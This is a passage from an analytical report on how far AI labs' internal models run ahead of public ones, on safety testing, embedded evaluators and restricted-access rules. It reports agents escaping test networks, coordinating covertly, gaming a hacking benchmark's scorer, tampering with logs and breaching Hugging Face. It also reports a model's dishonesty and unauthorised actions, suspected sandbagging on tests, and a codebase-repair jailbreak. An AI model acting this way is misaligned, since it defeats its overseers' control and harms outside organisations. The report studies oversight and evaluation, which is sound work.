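Fable may also differ from the model that Anthropic first described. According to the leaked drafts, that model was very expensive to run, and Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". A developer can cut a model's running costs without losing much ability, or sell a smaller model under a similar name. Anthropic says Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 is a successor to the Preview.

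The 33-day lag for Astra is a minimum. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported a release on 3 September, but the first customers were members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that a select group would get the model before it became broadly available. The version that solved the ten mathematics problems might have been weaker than the released model, if OpenAI kept training it through August, or stronger, if safety training reduced its ability. OpenAI could check by giving the released Astra the same ten problems and the same budget.

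In October OpenAI was working to release the Navier–Stokes model, but it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is that model. The launch summary in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists but doesn't mention the proof, which would have been an obvious selling point. A week later, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* still referred to an unreleased OpenAI model that had helped to prove hundreds of results, though it may have meant that the model was unreleased when it did the work.

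The published scores don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is as strong as OpenAI's internal Navier–Stokes model, whose performance the company described in September as a "step change". GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and by 9 percentage points on a test of scientific computing, both at less than a third of the cost, but neither test measures research mathematics. It could be a cheaper version of the Navier–Stokes model or a clearly weaker one. If it is as strong, the lag was 77 days from the first known use on 1 September. If it isn't, the lag had already passed 84 days when the Axios report appeared and was still growing.

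The replacement for the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra came nearly two months after OpenAI dropped that model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The full lag was longer, because OpenAI had been using 6.1 for an unknown time before dropping it.

Releasing a model also doesn't mean the public has caught up. When Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, OpenAI's agents had already spent two days using its successor to work on Millennium problems. Although the lag for Astra had nearly ended, the gap between OpenAI's best model and its best public one had probably widened. Similarly, in November OpenAI already had an internal model with better pretraining than GPT-6.2.

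### Estimates of the lag

The guess of three to six months in *Model access for third-parties* assumes that delays will grow as governments become more involved and stronger models need more checks. Faster safety testing and the need for revenue would tend to shorten delays, but the author expected them to matter less. Before Mythos, the author thought, researchers had lost little by waiting, because successive models were similar and the delays lasted only a few weeks.

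The dated cases fit the lower half of that range at best. The lag for Mythos was more than three months counting from February, or two counting from its announcement. For Astra, it was a little over one month from the announcement. The Navier–Stokes model could end up anywhere in the range. Three recent cases from two companies can't establish a typical lag, but they don't support the idea that the public is usually half a year behind.

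The author also thought it plausible, at perhaps 10%, that Mythos-level models would be the last generation anyone could buy. One commenter asked how companies would then keep their revenue growing. The author replied that they could sell improved versions of existing models, show investors the better ones in private, or take government money. The commenter's objection looks sound so far, because both companies have released newer models and OpenAI cut its prices by 20% when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

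Brinton reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's internal models stayed ahead for about seven months. That figure is the length of the lead, not the delay before any one model's release. Anthropic could have released several models in that time and still been using a better one on each release date.

The employees who spoke to Axios did not say how many months behind customers are. The "widening gap" that Yeni Şafak attributes to the Axios report is between what the top systems can do and what people can control, so it doesn't measure how far behind customers are.

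### What a month is worth

One way to turn months into ability uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every four months, roughly its recent pace, a lag of L months means that the internal model's horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/4)

A longer horizon also means a higher success rate on any given task. A common way to model this uses a curve that falls as tasks get longer:

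P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.86)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon. The exponent is an assumption, chosen so that a model completes 80% of tasks that are a fifth as long as its horizon. The table shows the results of both formulas and the equivalent lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many benchmarks into one score and has recently risen by 14 to 16 points a year.

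| Lag | Horizon of the internal model | Its success rate where the public model manages 50% | Lead on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times as long | 54% | About 1 point |
| 3 months | 1.7 times as long | 61% | About 4 points |
| 6 months | 2.8 times as long | 71% | 7 to 8 points |

By this calculation, a three-month lead is useful but modest. On tasks where the public model succeeds five times in ten, the internal model would succeed about six times. It would need a lead of about 15 months to succeed nine times in ten. Employees who describe a far larger difference may be right, but only if progress in their fields of interest has been much faster than the trend or they are comparing runs with very different budgets.

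A four-point lead on the index would be larger than the gap between the two leading companies' best public models. Epoch found Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra "neck and neck", according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But an average over many tests can hide a large difference on some of them. On OpenAI's own version of the index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored only slightly above the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, although they differed clearly on several other tests.

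### How a fixed lag becomes a larger gap

Even with steady doubling, the difference in hours grows. Suppose the public model has a horizon of 10 hours and the internal one, three months ahead, has a horizon of about 17. A year later, after three doublings, the horizons are 80 and about 135 hours. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from 7 hours to 55. For a project that takes 100 hours, only the internal model can now succeed more often than not.

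If progress also sped up, so that the doubling time fell from four months to two, a three-month lag would put customers behind by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.7.

*Model access for third-parties* illustrates an extreme version with numbers from the AI Futures model, a simulation of future AI progress. The numbers are for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research:

| Simulated date | Insiders | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Outsiders, 6 months behind |
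|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In the table, insiders in June 2028 work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders who are three months behind. By May 2029, they work 20 times as fast as outsiders three months behind and 189 times as fast as those six months behind. The author expects the table to overstate the problem, because many outsiders work in fields where AI helps less than it does in software. The figures also describe systems that nobody has built. They show how acceleration multiplies the effect of a delay, but they are poor evidence of how large the gap will be in 2029.

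Recent progress in pretraining has been uneven. Pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so customers would have missed almost none of its gains if a release had been delayed by three months, though later training was still improving the models. During a jump like the one in 2026, the same delay could leave customers with a much weaker model.

It is unclear whether the faster pace will last. In a footnote to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. If he is right, progress could slow once those investments have produced their gains. But he also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. If so, a delay of a few weeks would matter far more than it does now.

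Different abilities also improve at different rates. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, but showed very little progress on OpenAI's biology tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, did find large improvements in biology. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse than it could have. If he is right, scores could level off while real ability kept rising, and estimates of how much ability models gain in a given number of months would be too low.

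A pause in training can lengthen the release lag without much widening the gap in ability between internal and public models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got around its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Those eleven days count towards the release lag of any model waiting at the time. But OpenAI's internal models weren't improving through training during the pause, so the gap in ability should have grown little, if at all.

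### Scores that would settle the size of the gap

Dated scores would remove most of this guesswork. Each developer would record when its staff first used a model for real work. An outside body would test the model on problems that no developer had seen, using a fixed amount of inference compute. It would test the best public model in the same way, with safeguards switched off in both so that a refusal didn't count as a lack of ability. The lag on a given day would be the time since an internal model first scored as high as that day's best public model. If the best public model scored 60 on 1 December and an internal model had first reached 60 on 1 September, the lag would be three months.

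OpenAI's log-perplexity scores are close to this for pretraining, and Microsoft, a competitor, has since tested its own model on the same held-out text with OpenAI's permission. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, placed in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mowshowitz.

If Sol's base model scores about 0.82, it trails the unnamed model that began producing OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics, which scores about 0.76, by roughly 0.06. That gap is about three-quarters of the 0.08 step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The comparison is loose because OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected the older scores.

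The token problem becomes worse between companies. A model that divides text into longer tokens makes fewer predictions per page, but each one is harder. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which spreads the loss over the amount of text:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity / ln 2) / (average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.8 with four bytes per token, and another has 0.9 with five. The second predicts the text better despite its higher log-perplexity, because it needs only 0.26 bits per byte, compared with 0.29 for the first.

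Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity also misses the effects of later training, so it can show only how far a company's internal pretraining is ahead of its public models. The private test problems would have to measure the rest of the lead.

Publishing such scores shows competitors where a company stands. Pachocki says OpenAI weighed this and decided that shared safety measures mattered more. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report already contains equivalent scores for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information. Anthropic may also have a legal reason to wait. After its stock-market listing it was in a quiet period until 14 December, and Mowshowitz thinks investors could ask why such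 an important number wasn't in the prospectus. A developer worried about competitors could give its scores to an outside body immediately and let that body publish them a few months later. That would be too late to guide a customer's next purchase, but it would show whether the lag was growing.

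## What safety tests cover when a model is not public

Capability scores can show how far ahead an internal model is, but not whether it is safe to use. To judge safety, outsiders depend mainly on the system card, which describes one version of a model with one set of safeguards. The developer may also be running a copy with fewer safeguards, a specialised version and the next model, and the card's results may not apply to these.

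### What a system card reports

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers the restricted biology model's safeguards and its performance on both useful research tasks and tasks that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the High level in biology and chemistry but not the Critical level. The company's own Safety Advisory Group approved the plan for safeguards.

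The card leaves out test results for general abilities outside biology. OpenAI says Rosalind-5.5's abilities there are comparable to those of GPT-5.5, the general model it started from, and that both models had the same safety training. To judge whether Rosalind-5.5 could help AI improve itself, OpenAI relied on its existing assessment of GPT-5.5 because the extra training data was unrelated to that subject. Reusing results is a reasonable shortcut when the extra training is narrow, but someone who wants to know how often Rosalind-5.5 deceives its users has to look up tests of GPT-5.5 and assume that the biology training changed nothing relevant.

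The card dates from 3 June 2026 and concerns the release to approved organisations. It doesn't record when OpenAI's staff first used the model.

### Where a public model's results stop applying

Safeguards are the most obvious difference from public models. OpenAI trained Rosalind-5.5 "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", though it should still refuse malicious requests for help with weapons. OpenAI also chose not to run automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. It relies mainly on vetting customers, imposing security requirements on them and looking for abuse afterwards. Before release, a developer can measure how often a model refuses requests, but not how carefully customers will control their staff's accounts.

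Mythos 5 raises the same difficulty. AISI and others tried to break Fable 5's classifiers, but their results show little about what Project Glasswing's partners could do with Mythos 5, because the partners use it with the cyber safeguards lifted.

Extra inference compute can matter more than specialised training. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much inference compute as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro did better than Rosalind-5.5 on tests related to virology and the creation of biological threats, areas in which Rosalind had no specific training. A safety test may therefore understate what the same model can do with more compute. The difference in compute was far greater when OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Testing one agent also can't show what thousands of agents will do if they can communicate.

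General safety tests may miss a specialised model's most dangerous skill. GPT-4b micro was built to design protein sequences, so counting how often it refuses dangerous questions would reveal little. An assessor would need to test whether it can make a harmful protein work better, which is much harder to do safely.

Some internal models may never undergo a test at all. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, lists several that developers build without planning to release them:

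- Infrastructure models do internal jobs such as AI research or monitoring other models.
- Helpful-only models have no built-in refusals, so that researchers can measure what a model can do.
- Model organisms have had training that makes them misbehave, for use in safety experiments.
- Maliciously fine-tuned models have had extra training in dangerous subjects, to show how much an attacker could get out of a model.

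A small team might use a non-public model for research without anyone checking it against a danger threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models that have reached the Critical level or that it expects to reach it. As the essay points out, nobody would know if an untested model had reached that level. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed internal models but grouped them by name, so internal variants of Claude Opus 4.6 appear to share an entry with the public version, even if their safeguards differ.

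### The record for four models

The table covers the four restricted or internal models with the most evidence of ability in earlier sections, with separate rows for different versions. "None found" means that no published assessment was found, though private tests may exist.

| Model | Published safety assessment | Outside testers | Which use it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4b micro | None found | None found | – |
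| GPT-Rosalind, April 2026 version | None found | None found | – |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | System card, June 2026 | None named in the card | Release to approved organisations |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | System card | None found | Release to approved organisations |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI's cyber tests, spring 2026 | AISI | Limited release; no assessment found from before internal use |
| Claude Mythos 5 | System card, June 2026 | AISI and others, mainly on Fable 5's classifiers | Release to approved users |
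| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | None found | None found | – |

The assessments in the table all concern a release to customers. It is unclear whether any developer completed one before its own staff began using the model. OpenAI says it conducts a safety review before internal deployment, so it may have assessed the Navier–Stokes model without publishing the result.

Of the three missing assessments, that model's is the most serious, because it was the most capable and OpenAI started using it four days after training began. An outside team could hardly have completed a thorough assessment in that time. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the same model, AISI tested it in November, ten weeks after OpenAI first used it.

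OpenAI's launch post for the first Rosalind describes a "qualification and safety review process" that assessed customers rather than the model. Applicants had to show that their research was legitimate and their systems secure. The post reports scores for useful biology but none for dangerous requests, so the June card was an improvement.

METR's work also mostly follows public releases. As of 20 November, its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed 15 METR model evaluation reports going back to March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. All 15 concern models that their developers released, and none is about Mythos, GPT-Rosalind or GPT-6 Astra.

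### How OpenAI tests a biology model for danger

OpenAI used six tests to judge the biological risk from Rosalind-5.5:

| Test | What the model has to do | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 108 questions |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in procedures that scientists have used but not put online | 52 procedures, 156 questions |
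| Biorisk knowledge | Answer questions that would be obscure to people outside the field | Not stated |
| Virology troubleshooting | Identify the causes of failed experiments | Not stated |
| Protein binding | Pick the one protein in five that attaches to a target | 43 targets, 492 sites |
| DNA design | Write DNA that a given protein will bind strongly | 11 proteins, 550 prompts |

Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. OpenAI's threshold for concern on DNA design was beating a free, simple design program 80% of the time, and Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of it.

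The threshold for the protein test is 50% correct answers, compared with 20% for guessing. OpenAI reasons that errors compound over the many steps of a biological project. If a project has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole project succeeds only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. This reasoning is sound if each step can be attempted only once. An attacker who can tell when a step has failed could repeat it, so a model well below the threshold might still be useful to them.

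All six tests run on a computer. They measure whether a model knows or can work out the right answer, but not whether a person using it would succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI's reliance on them is understandable, because laboratory trials are slow and some would be dangerous.

Outside testers appear to have examined OpenAI's public models more closely than the restricted Rosalind-5.5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models, which rely on filters as well as training, refuse over 90%. SecureBio also supplied the questions for OpenAI's virology test of Rosalind-5.5, but the model's card doesn't say that SecureBio tested the model itself. Rosalind-5.5 refuses less than OpenAI's general models and is better at most biology, so an outside test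 of it would have been at least as valuable as the test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing, including an internal one, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills on networks that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models got out. OpenAI and Hugging Face announced the incident jointly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

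OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a "highly capable, internal-only research model" about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards. This is normal for a hacking test, since testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to, but it also removed a layer of protection that is in place when customers use a public model.

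METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reconstructed the behaviour of about 1,200 agents that were working in separate sandboxes on a test called ExploitGym. The agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents took under four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs. A test of one agent in one sandbox would have missed the coordination, which was a large part of the danger.

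OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, reports that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

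OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had stronger safeguards on the models it sold than on the one it was testing. The claim comes from OpenAI's own analysis after the event, and agents running under those guardrails might have behaved differently. OpenAI has since planned tighter network controls, more monitoring of models' reasoning, and changes to training.

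Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in all, or at most 18 person-days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that OpenAI had not redacted any information important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

The report was limited more by its scope than by its redactions. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), while Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Even the longer period starts well after the behaviour emerged in May. The report is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did in July, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI's training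 produced that behaviour.

METR has since said that a fuller investigation would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such work could take weeks or months.

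Other incidents suggest that this was not an isolated case. Claude models also escaped from test environments and got into outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, and METR was investigating those cases in October. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is one side's claim, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

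Internal testing worked better for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose dishonesty and unauthorised actions led OpenAI to cancel the release. By then, the company had already been using the model for an unknown time. A test that stops a release protects against the risks of internal use only if it comes before that use or the company also restricts how its own staff use the model.

### Finding faults through users or through time

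Patel's case for early release depends partly on numbers, since millions of users will run into faults that a small team misses. Simple statistics support him. If a team runs n independent tests and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about

3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be almost 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. If only a few hundred approved researchers use the model, a rare fault may never occur often enough for anyone to recognise it.

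But users have to notice a fault and report it. A programmer who finds that a model lied about running a test will probably complain. Someone who discovers how to get past a biology filter may keep quiet and use the method, or share it with others who want it. Wide release is therefore a good way to find dishonesty and carelessness in ordinary work but a poor way to find weaknesses that criminals value.

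A specialist team can also find common faults quickly without millions of users. While OpenAI could still change Sol's safeguards, SecureBio's testers discovered that the model was answering about a third of high-risk prompts. The best argument for holding a model back is that the developer can repair a weakness before an attacker can use it. After release, developers and attackers start looking for weaknesses at the same time.

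The extra time helps only if the developer uses it. OpenAI had more than two months between the first signs of the behaviour and the Hugging Face breach, and the model was not public during that time. Restricting access didn't prevent the harm, because the people who could see the problem didn't act on it.

Public use might not have revealed the problem either, because the agents were taking a hacking test in large numbers, with reduced safeguards and a shared network, and customers don't normally use a model under those conditions. Release would have shown how the model behaves with product safeguards, but OpenAI would still have needed to test its internal set-up separately. A period of restriction with expert testing seems the better first step for risks to the outside world, followed by wider use to find the rarer faults. Neither helps much with risks inside the company unless someone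 examines the internal systems.

### What early access adds

Most outside testing takes place shortly before release. OpenAI says it has given independent evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the evaluators examined long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

AISI has produced some of the most useful results from this kind of access. It saw that GPT-6 Astra tended to make unauthorised attacks when the cyber classifiers were off, which a customer using the normal product would have found much harder to discover. But AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before the public release, which is enough time to delay a launch or tighten a filter but probably not to retrain the model.

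Testing a nearly finished model also misses whatever happened during its development. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the organisation, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. It gives three general reasons:

1. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor.
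2. The risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
3. A model may behave differently because it recognises a test.

METR has already tried testing models without waiting for their release. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also draws on private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. Anthropic was already holding back Mythos, so METR probably had access to it. The exercise showed that companies can let outsiders test internal models without publishing all their secrets, though the four companies approved which private facts METR could disclose.

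A review of a company's own report can leave out a newer model. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, whose argument about the danger of a model automating research covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The argument didn't apply to Mythos, which was more capable. METR published its original and updated reviews and explained the differences, which makes it easier to see how the company's answers changed the review.

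### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. By early December, Anthropic had largely done this for one organisation. OpenAI had signed agreements with four, on narrower terms.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may redact information only in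 narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

Because of that right, readers of METR's November findings knew that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, even though they couldn't check METR's estimate of the company's progress.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

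Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Anthropic's use of the consulting firm Accenture fits poorly with that principle, because Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but its reports will be less convincing than METR's, because METR takes no payment for such assessments.

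OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its programme on 16 November. The table sets its four agreements beside Anthropic's with METR.

| Evaluator | Subject | Staff and time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, from October | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their own alignment or controls | Six people, four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say |
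| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not found | Narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, from early December | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not found | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

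According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will look at training, tests and internal use, and can publicly explain the limits of its work. METR will be able to run samples from several stages of a training run, where it might see misbehaviour emerge, as happened before the Hugging Face breach.

However, the evaluators still have much less access than employees do. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily discourage employees from reporting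 problems.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident before the company fired him. He called the original pledge an "awkward overpromise". His dismissal may give him reasons to be critical, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports him by stating that the evaluator's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

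Under an agreement with OpenAI, staff at Transluce, an outside organisation, will test at least one internal-only model and can read its unedited reasoning. They may publish results only for released models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it. The publishing limit protects OpenAI's trade secrets, but a serious fault in an internal model could remain unknown outside OpenAI and its foundation.

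Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. This check would have been valuable before July, when OpenAI already had warnings and failed to act on them. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release models.

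## Who gets access, and whether limits reduce misuse

Outside evaluators can examine a model and the company that built it, but they can't examine every customer. Who the customers are matters a great deal for a restricted model, because the developer has usually lifted some safeguards for them. OpenAI describes its trusted-access arrangements as the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so its admission rules have to prevent some of the misuse that refusals prevent in a public model.

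### Rosalind's three tests

An organisation that wants GPT-Rosalind has to pass three tests, according to OpenAI's *Request access*:

- Beneficial use: it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health or strengthening biodefence.
- Governance and safety oversight: it has a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who is accountable for safety.
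- Controlled access with enterprise-grade security: it gives the model only to people with an approved need, limits their permissions, removes access promptly when the need ends, and protects accounts from takeover.

The applicant certifies the answers, shows a government ID and gives basic information about the business. OpenAI also runs compliance checks on applicants outside government. Government bodies have a separate route, for work such as biosecurity and preparing for epidemics.

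Some of these requirements are much easier to check than others. OpenAI can verify a passport or a company registration, but "clear public benefit" is a matter of judgement, and the governance test depends heavily on what the applicant declares. A large drug company will already have most of the required procedures, but a dishonest applicant could write them down without following them.

OpenAI has widened the programme in steps. It announced access for biodefence work in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, then added a sponsored plan for academics in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

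| Date in 2026 | Who became eligible |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Qualified Enterprise customers in the United States |
| 29 May | Vetted biodefence developers and US government partners |
| Early June | Eligible organisations worldwide, including some without an Enterprise account |
| 11 September | The same organisations, as the model left its preview stage |
| 15 October | Academic laboratories at US universities, with sponsored access |
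| 30 October | Nobody new: GPT-Rosalind-6 kept the existing rules |

Approved organisations can get different models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading papers and analysing data, and uses Rosalind-5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology and includes Rosalind-6, but requires a further review. The tiers let OpenAI admit more scientists without giving all of them the model with the fewest safeguards.

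Customers on either tier may use Rosalind only for internal work, so a start-up can't build it into a product for other biologists. According to Infobae, customers must also have a qualified person review Rosalind-6's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or a major decision.

### How Anthropic chose the Mythos partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners the company chose at the start, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to these partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

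On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the new partners included Samsung and NATO.

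Both companies require good security from their customers. OpenAI also asks whether a research organisation is doing worthwhile work responsibly, whereas Anthropic asked how many people would suffer if attackers broke an organisation's software. A small, well-run company with a few thousand users might pass tests like Rosalind's and still have had no chance of joining Glasswing. Anthropic's criterion is a sensible way to distribute a scarce tool for finding flaws, because repairing widely used software also protects people without access to the tool.

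Limiting access to the 200 or so Glasswing partners leaves out nearly everyone else, though. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if the number is only 200,000, the partners were about 0.1% of them.

In October Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's application-based system. Security teams can now apply to its Cyber Verification Program for one of three tiers, each of which includes Claude Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access.

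### Who got in

The known customers are mostly large or famous. OpenAI has named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific, the Allen Institute and Novo Nordisk as Rosalind users. This doesn't prove that small applicants are refused, because a company has more reason to advertise a famous customer than to advertise a five-person laboratory.

Neither company appears to have published the more useful figures, which are the numbers of applications, refusals and withdrawn approvals by country and size of organisation. OpenAI tells applicants only that those it can't admit now "may be eligible for future access". Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are strict, or whether they mainly exclude dangerous applicants or poor ones.

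### The June 2026 restrictions

In June the US government began to influence who could use the strongest models. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. The directive covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

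According to The New Indian Express, Anthropic said it could not reliably apply the ban to foreign nationals alone, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government's reasons are known mostly secondhand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

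If that account is right, the case illustrates why cyber safeguards are hard to design. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and an attacker can use the same finding. A filter that blocks every request to find flaws would also block routine maintenance.

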